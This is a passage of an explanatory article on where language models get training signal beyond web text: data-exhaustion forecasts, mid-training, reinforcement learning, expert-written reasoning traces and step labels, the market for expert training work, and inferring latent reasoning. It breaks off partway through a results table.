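# Sources of training signal beyond the pre-training corpus: written reasoning, designed environments and deployment data

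## What training signal is and why existing text runs short of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which usually number in the billions, and training adjusts those parameters in many small steps. Training signal is whatever indicates which way to adjust them at each step, such as the token that actually came next in a document or a score for a finished answer.

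The largest share of this signal has so far come from the corpus, the existing text and code that developers gather mainly from the web. Models have learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else from it. The corpus contains much less of what developers now want models to learn, such as the steps behind a finished proof or the course of a week-long project. Companies and researchers have therefore turned to other sources, and they disagree about which can supply what is missing.

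### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model works through passages of the corpus and predicts each token from the ones before it. For a passage of T tokens, the loss that training tries to reduce is, in the form that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*,

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A position adds 0.69 to the sum if p was one half, and 4.6 if it was one percent. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the document is already the correct answer, and this made it possible to train on trillions of tokens. But the formula gives a comma the same weight as a digit that determines the result of a calculation, and it trains the model to continue text the way web text tends to continue. In an example from Lambert's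 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after pre-training alone, completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continues with fragments about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

Mid-training keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, describes it as a planned stage in which developers shift the mixture toward curated text, often heavy in reasoning or instructions. Continued pre-training is nearly the same procedure, but the term more often refers to specialising an existing model, and Wolfe concedes that the boundary is blurry. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* describes experiments in which mid-training used 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science, less than a five-hundredth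 of the 15 trillion or more that pre-training can use. Across more than 500 controlled runs, overall reasoning scores rose three- to fourfold. One model, Granite-3.3-8B, went from solving 16.9% of a set of mathematics problems to solving 75.5%, and its typical answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254. But Nemotron-H-8B, already good at these problems, slipped from 66.6% to 61.6% and pulled ahead only after reinforcement learning. Even so, a small amount of well-chosen text changed how most of these models worked through a problem, which a much larger amount of ordinary text had not done.

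Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with chosen responses and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The loss is the one described above, but Lambert explains that the data and the masking differ. Tokens in the request do not count toward the loss, so the model learns to answer questions and not to write them. Around a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point, and returns diminish quickly after that. The signal is as dense as in pre-training, with a target for every response token, but a person or another model has to produce each response. Many developers then add a round of preference tuning, where the signal is a comparison between a better response and a worse one.

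Reinforcement learning dispenses with the example response. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the update makes the better attempts more probable. One common method, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same task. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

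Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Using the sample standard deviation instead gives +1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

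If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Many versions also penalize drift from a reference model, which can still change the parameters but carries no information about the task. A task is useful only while the model passes it some of the time. As the model improves, it passes more of the old tasks every time, so developers need harder ones.

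Dividing by the standard deviation gives a successful attempt an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) at a pass rate of p, so a single success in sixteen attempts gets +3.87. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Dropping it also reduces the effect of a rare success on a hard problem, which may be the attempt the model can learn most from.

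The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the final ones, so the whole training sequence is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and then training on a further 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The reasoning version then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, post-training took about nine days and the earlier stages about 47. The team deliberately added reasoning traces, the written steps between a question and its answer, to the mid-training data rather than relying on the web to provide them, and it used synthetic examples with long traces for fine-tuning.

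### Quantity, quality and coverage

People may mean different things by a "data shortage". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three meanings in its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

Training data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding tasks at the present level of difficulty. Data are short of quality when they show a skill poorly. Adding step-by-step expert solutions to difficult mathematics problems would help, as would adding harder tasks or removing bad pages. Data lack coverage when they do not show a skill at all, such as operating machines in a factory.

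The essay's most useful example of missing coverage is the financial model in Excel. A developer may have many finished workbooks but no record of anyone building one. A language model can learn from the workbooks how analysts lay out assumptions and link sheets, but not which figures an analyst looked up first or what she did when the balance sheet failed to balance. Another ten thousand finished workbooks would add more data without filling that gap.

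Forethought judges that limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from scaling up pre-training. For more ambitious uses, the concern is coverage. Code is abundant, for example, but much less data demonstrates good taste in choosing research questions. The essay concludes that scarce data will slow AI progress but not stop it, partly because models could construct data better than any human example. That last claim needs separate treatment, and the classification does not depend on it.

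### Products without processes

Like the Excel workbook, most documents are written to give readers a result, and readers seldom want to know how the author reached it. A published proof omits the approaches that failed. An accepted bug fix shows the new code and perhaps a line of explanation, but not the hours spent looking for the bug.

When a bare answer directly follows a problem in the corpus, the next-token loss trains the model to produce the answer immediately, without working it out first. Before mid-training, Granite gave 120-token answers, as one would expect from a model trained mostly on finished results without the reasoning behind them.

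Some existing text does describe processes, including tutorials, worked examples in textbooks and long forum threads, and programmers have written an unusual amount of it. Forethought attributes current models' grasp of the Transformer, the network design most of them use, to millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and codebases, and doubts that the original paper would have been enough. Other occupations have nothing comparable. In the essay *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue calls tacit knowledge and undocumented processes the "dark matter of the internet" and observes that web coverage is nearly always thin where AI systems do badly. The essay also asserts that models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at software if they had the same coverage there. This is a guess, because software also differs from law in that a program can be run and tested in seconds,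 and the comparison cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of fast testing.

Long chains of tool use are scarcer still. A model that repairs a large program issues a command, reads the output, edits a file, runs the tests and starts again, sometimes hundreds of times. People work in much the same way, but they don't record their commands and second thoughts, and they had little reason to until models could act as agents, so the web holds millions of repaired programs but few full records of a repair. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that pre-training had the entire internet to use, while reinforcement learning has no equivalent corpus yet and people must construct most of the tasks from scratch. The first reasoning models could use mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers that were already online, but according to willdepue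 the hard ones are running out too.

### How much text remains

Researchers began to forecast when the corpus would run out before most of these other gaps drew attention. The research organisation Epoch AI published its first projection in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The group revised its forecast two years later in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

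Two findings account for most of the change. The earlier work assumed that good text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and papers, which gave an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. Other research showed that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The date also depended on how developers chose to train. Training a smaller model on more text makes it cheaper to run, and developers who took this practice to an extreme would have reached the limit as early as 2025.

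Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, at the end of 2024. He argued that there is only one internet and compared existing human text to fossil fuel. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, a response to the talk, concluded that new information has to come either from search whose answers can be verified or from contact with the world.

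Part of this forecast has come true. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) assumes that compute budgets at the leading companies already exceed the supply of unique high-quality web text. According to Forethought, scarce text was a reason for AI progress to slow in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the pace. The forecasters wrote in 2024 that using up the text would not necessarily halt progress, though they thought sustaining it beyond 2030 would require innovations.

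The 2024 estimate is still in use. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites it as a range of 200 to 500 trillion tokens, and willdepue uses 300 trillion. New pages keep appearing, but people did not write all of them. A Pew Research Center analysis of AI authorship on the web cites Dolezal and colleagues (2026), who put the figure at 35% for new material in the Internet Archive.

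Developers have three ways to get more out of the text there is. They can relax their filters, repeat the text or rewrite it.

One widely used open dataset keeps only one or two percent of the Common Crawl web archive after filtering, or about 3.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion. Mohri and colleagues tested whether the discarded pages are useless. They drew a sample of about 670 million tokens from the archive, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of various sizes on each version until further training stopped helping. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. These larger models even benefited from added documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. So the discarded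 text is useful for training, but benefiting from it can take a great deal of compute. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full 240-trillion-token crawl might overtake a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations of training compute, twenty times what the 2024 forecast expected the largest training run to use in 2028.

The standard result, from Muennighoff and colleagues, is that up to four passes over the same text train a model almost as well as new text would, but further passes soon add little (summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026).

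The effect is much more severe at small scale. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model with 150 million parameters stopped gaining from plain repetition early on and then got worse. Better training techniques can recover some of the lost performance. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model repeatedly on 100 million tokens and cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by penalizing large parameter values much more strongly and retuning the other training settings. They then added a second loss on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The benefit grew with model size over the range they tried, but their datasets were more than ten thousand times smaller than Olmo 3's, so the multiplier may not hold for a large model. The 2024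 estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the older gains from repetition, so multiplying it by those gains would count them twice.

Rewriting uses one model to turn existing pages into new training text for another. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to do this faithfully, and warns that using synthetic text indiscriminately can lead to model collapse, in which a model loses its ability to generalise. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that retains some human writing.

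All of these methods mainly relieve the shortage of quantity, and careful filtering or rewriting can also raise quality, but they do little for coverage. Training on a finished workbook for a fifth time does not teach a model how the analyst built it, and a faithful paraphrase of a proof omits the same failed approaches as the original.

Four proposed sources could supply the training signal that existing text lacks. Experts can write out their reasoning as they work, so that models can imitate the process as well as the product. Models can infer the unwritten reasoning behind existing text and then train on those inferences. People can design environments and graders for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Developers can also train models on deployment data, meaning the requests, edits, follow-up messages and outcomes that accumulate once a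 model is in use.

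## The case for having experts write out their reasoning

If no text shows what an analyst does when a balance sheet doesn't balance, a developer can hire an analyst to write down her steps as she works. The developer then trains the model on her account by supervised fine-tuning, as with any other example response.

Experts know much that never reached the corpus because nobody had a reason to write it down. A litigator knows which clauses tend to cause trouble, and a physician knows when to distrust a diagnosis that fits all the symptoms. Training on experts' written reasoning also requires no grader, unlike reinforcement learning. A 3,000-token reasoning trace supplies 3,000 training targets, even if the model would never have solved the problem by itself or nobody can write a test for the answer. This is a large advantage for work such as legal memos and poems, which have no answer key.

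The expense may also be easy to justify. Brendan Foody is the chief executive of Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he argued that what a poet teaches a model once reaches billions of users, so Mercor can afford to pay some of the best poets $150 an hour.

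Experiments support the premise that written steps provide training signal that final answers alone do not. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and their worked solutions. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer directly. Some of that gap probably comes from the extra computation a model can do when it writes out steps before answering.

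*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports a newer comparison outside mathematics, on questions where the evidence conflicts and the right response is sometimes to refuse. Two models were each trained on answers alone and, separately, on answers preceded by a reasoning trace. With traces, their scores for answer quality rose by 12 and 17 points, and the share of their refusals that were warranted rose by about 19 points. The runs with traces used 3 to 6% more source examples, too few to explain much of the improvement. This result supports including traces but doesn't show that a person should write them, and most of the evidence on that question is less favourable.

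### Solutions, step labels and recordings

Experts can contribute their reasoning in several forms. An expert can write a full solution for the model to imitate. She can also mark each step of a model's solution as right or wrong, and those marks are used to train a second model to judge reasoning. Or a developer can record the expert's screen as she works, which captures her searches, edits and false starts without requiring her to describe them.

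Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, each with a full solution written by a person. The researchers told the writers to explain their work as much as possible but let them keep their own styles. After checking whether workers agreed on the answers, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors.

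Imitating these solutions soon reached its limits. The team judged that even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would probably need at least a hundred times more data, or at least 750,000 problems, to solve 80% of the test problems. Training the smaller model repeatedly on the same solutions made it overconfident, and it solved fewer problems when given 100 tries at each. Using the data to train a verifier worked better. The researchers sampled 100 solutions per problem from a briefly fine-tuned model, checked each final answer, and trained the verifier to predict which solutions were correct. Picking the solution with the highest verifier score helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. The model first learned from the human solutions, but most of the further gain came from its own attempts, checked against an answer key.

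A verifier of this kind learns to accept solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. Step labels are meant to prevent this. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step in a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition problems. A positive label meant the step was correct and reasonable, a negative label meant it was not, and a neutral label covered doubtful cases, such as a valid step that leads nowhere useful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

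The labels train what the field calls a process reward model. It reads the problem and the solution, and after the last token of each step it predicts one more token, which stands for the label. Training raises the probability of the label that the person chose, so the loss is the ordinary next-token loss applied at the ends of steps. The team used labels only up to the first mistake, because finding that mistake is all a person has to do to judge the whole solution. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives to step i being correct, the score of a solution with n steps is

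S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to about 0.08, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. This team used the score to choose among many solutions. Developers can also use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which the team left for later work.

The reward model chose a correct solution from many samples for 78.2% of a held-out set of competition problems. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it chose correctly among 100 solutions for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

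The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with small models and identical data, and step labels again gave better results. But human labels were too expensive for that experiment, so they used the large reward model to generate the labels instead.

The scarcity of human labour also shaped the original data collection. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), only about 5% of PRM800K comes from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the team selected wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly, since those were certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. In the small-scale experiments, a similar selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random solutions.

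Later researchers mostly looked for ways to do without human labellers. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes expert step labelling as prohibitively expensive at scale. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute, in which a model finishes a solution many times from a given step, and the step is treated as sound if the completions often reach the right answer. This method needs an answer key, so unlike human labelling, it can't be used in fields without one. *ScalePRM* aims to produce labels without people or known answers, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions recent work that uses formal verification tools.

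Step labels also become less certain when the work is less like mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer a question. The research team checked 50 sequences of steps by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. An audit compared the labeller with a stronger model on each type of step, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 on answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on whether a passage of reasoning had contributed anything new. That last figure is rough, because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. Still, if "useful thought" has no settled meaning, hiring better labellers will only partly solve the problem.

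### Human solutions against a reasoning model's traces

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether people can write the long, exploratory traces that reasoning models now produce. The team, based mainly at NVIDIA, took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, most of them at about the level of the American high-school olympiad rounds. The volunteers who solved them were former competitors, by then students, professors and engineers.

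They produced four versions of the solutions:

1. The volunteers documented their thinking in great detail. The researchers told them not to copy the style of reasoning models.
2. The solutions gained marked phases, with headings for restating the problem, trying a simple approach, hitting an obstacle and trying something else.
3. A new section near the start worked through special cases or much simpler versions of the problem, as a teacher might suggest to a student.
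4. The team rearranged the steps into the order in which a solver might have discovered them.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on each version separately. They also fine-tuned it on 50 traces that Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for the same problems, choosing traces of roughly similar length. Each model then made 64 attempts at every problem in Comp-Math-24-25, a test of 256 problems from high-school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average share of attempts that were correct and the share of problems on which the most common answer was correct.

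| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Average tokens | Attempts correct | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4 after a model edited it, with instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
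| Version 4 after a model edited it, with instructions and examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions by a non-reasoning model | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Traces by QwQ | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Traces by QwQ with wrong final answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| *No fine-tuning, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt* | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| *Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, for comparison* | – | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

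Fine-tuning on the human solutions worked about as well as no fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4% with some of QwQ's traces in its prompt, and only version 1 of the human solutions matched that. Fine-tuning on twenty of QwQ's traces raised the score to 17.1%, well above the 11.7% of a non-reasoning mathematics model more than twice its size. No round of careful revision to the human solutions improved on the first draft's score, though the four scores differ by less than two points and their exact order may mean little.

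Du and colleagues then varied the QwQ traces to see what made them effective. Results did not suffer when the traces had wrong final answers, covered easier problems, or came from only ten problems with five traces each. Longer traces helped slightly, up to about 6,000 tokens. Training on these sets produced scores between 18% and 24%, so almost any selection of the reasoning model's traces gave better results than the best human set.

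### Why the human solutions taught so little

One explanation the researchers considered is that people write up a solution after they have found it, so they tend to state the answer first and justify it afterwards, which hides how they found it. A model working toward the conclusion that a triangle is equilateral might instead establish that two angles are equal, then that the third equals them, and only then state the conclusion. Version 4 was meant to correct the order. It scored 4.5%, against 3.9% for version 3 and 5.5% for the original, so the change brought the model hardly any closer to 19.3%.

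That counts against the explanation, but less than it seems to, because the team was rearranging finished solutions. It could put the written steps into a plausible order, but it could not restore wrong turns that the solver had forgotten or thought too silly to mention. A transcript of someone talking while working on a new problem would be a better test, but the study had none.

The phrases typical of reasoning models can be ruled out with more confidence. Version 2 added headings such as "But wait..." to the human solutions, and this brought no improvement. When the researchers removed the ten most frequent phrases of this sort from QwQ's traces, the score fell only from 19.3% to 18.7%.

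Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style is the cause. Several people wrote the human solutions in different styles, and 50 examples may be too few for a model to learn what they have in common. The results from the edited versions fit this explanation, since a single model rewrote all the solutions and the score roughly doubled. But the editing also shortened the text, by more than half in one case, and may have changed the reasoning. Having one person write all 50 solutions would have tested the explanation more cleanly.

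Human writing may also be too unlike what the model would produce. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shape of Thought* by training smaller models on existing human solutions, including those in GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B reached 39% on the GSM8K test after training on human solutions and 58% after training on correct solutions by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. It reached 59% after training on solutions in which Gemma got the wrong answer. Human solutions also gave the worst results on competition mathematics and programming.

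The researchers then had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. Trained on the paraphrases, Gemma-2-9B improved from 30% to 37% on competition problems, compared with 34% for the version trained on the larger model's own correct solutions. In programming, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 28% to 46%, almost matching the 47% it reached with model-written solutions. So the human solutions had useful content, but these models learned poorly from the way it was written.

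It is less clear what about the form mattered. The researchers measured how natural the text was to the model by its perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts more easily. The paraphrases of the competition solutions scored 3.87, only slightly below the originals at 4.00. A familiar style also cannot make up for bad reasoning. When Gemma-2-2B was trained only on model-written solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, its accuracy was 8%, compared with 17% when it was trained on human solutions, even though its loss on the flawed text was lower from the start.

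The two studies agree more than it appears from their headline numbers. In both, rewriting the human text with a model brought it close to the level of ordinary model-written solutions. The much larger advantage in Du and colleagues' results came from a reasoning model's traces, which include checking and backtracking that neither the volunteers nor an editing model managed to imitate. Reinforcement learning can produce such traces directly, without human examples.

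The NVIDIA result covers only 50 problems, one subject and one base model, so it may not generalise far. The team also tried Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but couldn't use them for the comparison because even QwQ's traces failed to improve them past the baseline. QwQ belongs to the same family as the model trained on its traces, which may have made those traces unusually easy to learn from. The researchers remain optimistic that carefully curated human reasoning could work, even in small amounts. They released all four versions and plan to make the writing more consistent.

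More fundamentally, the experiment does not test the strongest argument for experts, which is that they can supply knowledge the model lacks. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies, concludes that a few demonstrations can bring out strong behaviour only when the base model already has the underlying skill. Du and colleagues likewise assume that 50 examples teach little new knowledge and mainly change how the model approaches a problem. Qwen2.5-32B had already learned a lot of mathematics, so a fair test would use a field that the corpus covers poorly.

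Such tests are scarce. *SARA* (2026) includes one on detecting faked audio, a task at which models that can reason about sound are still weak. Models learned more from synthetic traces than from human-written labels. But the synthetic traces followed a taxonomy drawn from an earlier study of how people annotate such recordings, so human expertise still guided them. The comparison was only a step toward another goal, and the researchers still expect expert annotation to be more reliable for diagnosing a model's reasoning, if someone can pay for it. Examples with machine-written reasoning have so far done better here as well, but a single side experiment is weak evidence for a general rule.

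Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Reason* that developers of small and medium-sized models increasingly train on reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, because this avoids expensive human curation. But companies building the most capable model in a field have no better model to copy from, and they are the main buyers of expert work.

### The trade in expert work

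OpenAI's Project Mercury is the best-known example. El Chmouri (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, from firms such as JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, at $150 an hour. Some current business students also took part. Applicants spoke to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, answered questions on financial statements and took a modelling test.

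Each contractor was to submit about one financial model a week, for a transaction such as a restructuring or a stock-market listing. They wrote a prompt in simple terms and then built the model in Excel, following the industry's conventions, including those for margins and italicized percentages. A reviewer sent comments, and the contractor fixed the problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

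Forethought cites the project as an example of experts producing demonstrations for training. But a prompt and a corrected workbook show only a request and a finished product, and El Chmouri's account mentions no recording of the bankers at work or written explanation of their choices. If OpenAI collected only what he describes, it gained excellent workbooks matched to clear requests, which raises quality, but it didn't capture most of the process of building them.

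The wider trade in expert work has grown large. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody said experts had worked 2.5 million hours through the company in a single quarter. At $150 an hour, the rate he used as an example, that would come to $375 million.

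Pay varies widely. Recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports even higher pay at the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, found that typical advertised rates for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

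Foody describes a shift, especially from 2024, away from people writing example responses and toward experts building tasks and graders, with the model producing the attempts, so this spending should not be read as support for written reasoning. Even the poets mostly seem to fit this pattern. Asked what they do, Foody gave the example of a poet writing a rubric, much as an English professor would for an essay, along with a desirable response.

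Many projects combine the two kinds of work. The journalist Josh Dzieza followed a writer and contractor he calls Katya in an investigation that appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). She joined several hundred people who invented requests a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. One item took hours. Nobody told her whose model the work was for, and the project stopped two days after she started. Hundreds of writers who come and go so quickly are likely to produce the mixture of styles that Du and colleagues blame for their weak results.

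### Cost, borrowed text and tacit knowledge

A trace that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500, so 7,500 of them, the size of GSM8K's training set, would cost about $11 million. A large developer could afford that, but it would need such a set for each of hundreds of occupations and would have to replace each set as the models improved. A model, by contrast, can write hundreds of traces for one problem, as QwQ did for Du and colleagues, who could then choose among them. The supply of expert traces is also limited because expertise takes years to build, whereas each job lasts only until a model can imitate it, as Longreads notes in its excerpt from Dzieza's investigation. And a demonstration can raise a model only to about the level of the person who gave it.

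Buyers also have to consider whether the expert wrote the text. A contractor on an hourly wage can draft with a chatbot and edit the result. The developer then pays an expert's rate for reasoning a model could already produce, and doesn't get the expert's tacit knowledge. Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start, but such software cannot easily detect whether a worker composed a sentence or copied it from a second device.

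The boundary is also blurring by design. Foody thinks that a lawyer writing a memo should definitely use a chatbot and that the experts building Mercor's environments should too. That makes sense when the expert's job is to set a task and judge the answer, but less when the product is the expert's own reasoning. In the experiments above, human text trained models better after a model had rewritten it, so a developer that keeps whatever raises its test scores may end up preferring submissions with more machine writing.

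The most serious limit is that some expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts cannot put it into words. The argument for having them write out their reasoning is strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down, and some of that knowledge is unwritten because it is tacit. An experienced radiologist may see that a scan looks wrong before she can say why. If she has to explain her reasoning on a form, she may give a sensible justification that played no part in her judgment, and the model will then learn that justification. Li and colleagues similarly warn that traces in general may rationalise an answer or hide what caused it.

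Psychologists have a partial remedy in the think-aloud protocol, in which people say what they are thinking while they solve a problem. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) treats such protocols as direct, real-time evidence of how learners think. It also describes an "expert blind spot", the tendency of experts to overlook beginners' misconceptions and overestimate what beginners already know. An expert writing for a model may skip a step the model needs because she no longer notices taking it. Thinking aloud would capture some of the hesitations and false starts that a written solution omits, but not thoughts that never become conscious.

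Screen recording doesn't require experts to put anything into words, and Forethought suggests it as one way to gather the missing data on AI research. Li and colleagues warn that when developers cut records of agents' work down to the successful path, they remove the failures, retries and recoveries that show which actions mattered. The same would apply to recordings of people. But even a complete recording would show, for example, an analyst opening a company's annual report, reading for a minute and lowering her growth assumption from 6% to 4%, without showing what she had read that changed her mind.

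## The case for inferring the missing reasoning from existing text

Suppose the analyst who cut her growth assumption from 6% to 4% also wrote a report on the company. Two pages before the new figure, she mentions that the company has lost its largest customer. A careful reader can connect the two facts even though the analyst never does.

Several research groups want models to do this kind of reading across the corpus and then train on the connections they find. These researchers accept that most documents leave out the reasoning behind them, but they argue that a model can often recover the missing signal by inferring that reasoning from the text.

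If the missing reasoning can be inferred from existing text, the supply of training data is enormous. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, point out that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly confines developers to mathematics and programming. Court opinions have no answer key, but judges had to think to write them, and a great many exist. Inferring that thinking doesn't require paying an expert $150 an hour, and the result can be checked against the opinion itself.

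### One passage with its reasoning restored

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, call the inferred reasoning a latent thought, where "latent" means unobserved. The problem below, slightly reworded from the paper, illustrates the idea.

- **Original text:** Two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35. The greater of them is 324.
- **Inferred thought:** Call the squares n² and (n + 1)². Their difference is 2n + 1, so 2n + 1 = 35 and n = 17. The greater square is 18² = 324.
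- **Prediction it improves:** the number 324.

A model given only the original text has to produce 324 in one step. Suppose it assigns 324 a probability of 2% without the thought and 90% when the thought comes first. Adding the thought then reduces 324's contribution to the next-token loss from 3.9 to 0.1. The model also learns the algebra, which works for differences other than 35.

### Latent-thought training

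Ruan and colleagues treat a text X as the product of an unseen thought Z. In probability terms, the writer first has the thought and then writes the text:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

The training procedure has five steps.

1. Cut each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. Show a model one chunk and the three before it, and ask for the background knowledge and reasoning that lead to the chunk. The model's answer is a sample from q(Z | X), its guess at the thought given the text.
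3. Flip a coin for each pair. On heads, put the thought before the chunk, which trains the model to think and then write. On tails, put it after the chunk, which trains the model to infer thoughts from text. Special markers set the thoughts apart and indicate the order.
4. Train on the result with the ordinary next-token loss.
5. Have the improved model write new thoughts, and repeat.

The team first tested the procedure without the repetition. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. TinyLlama, a much less capable model with 1.1 billion parameters, then trained on the pages and thoughts together. Every run used 8 billion training tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in MATH, a set of competition problems, and in GSM8K.

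| Training data for TinyLlama | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated about 16 times | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of new text, no repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
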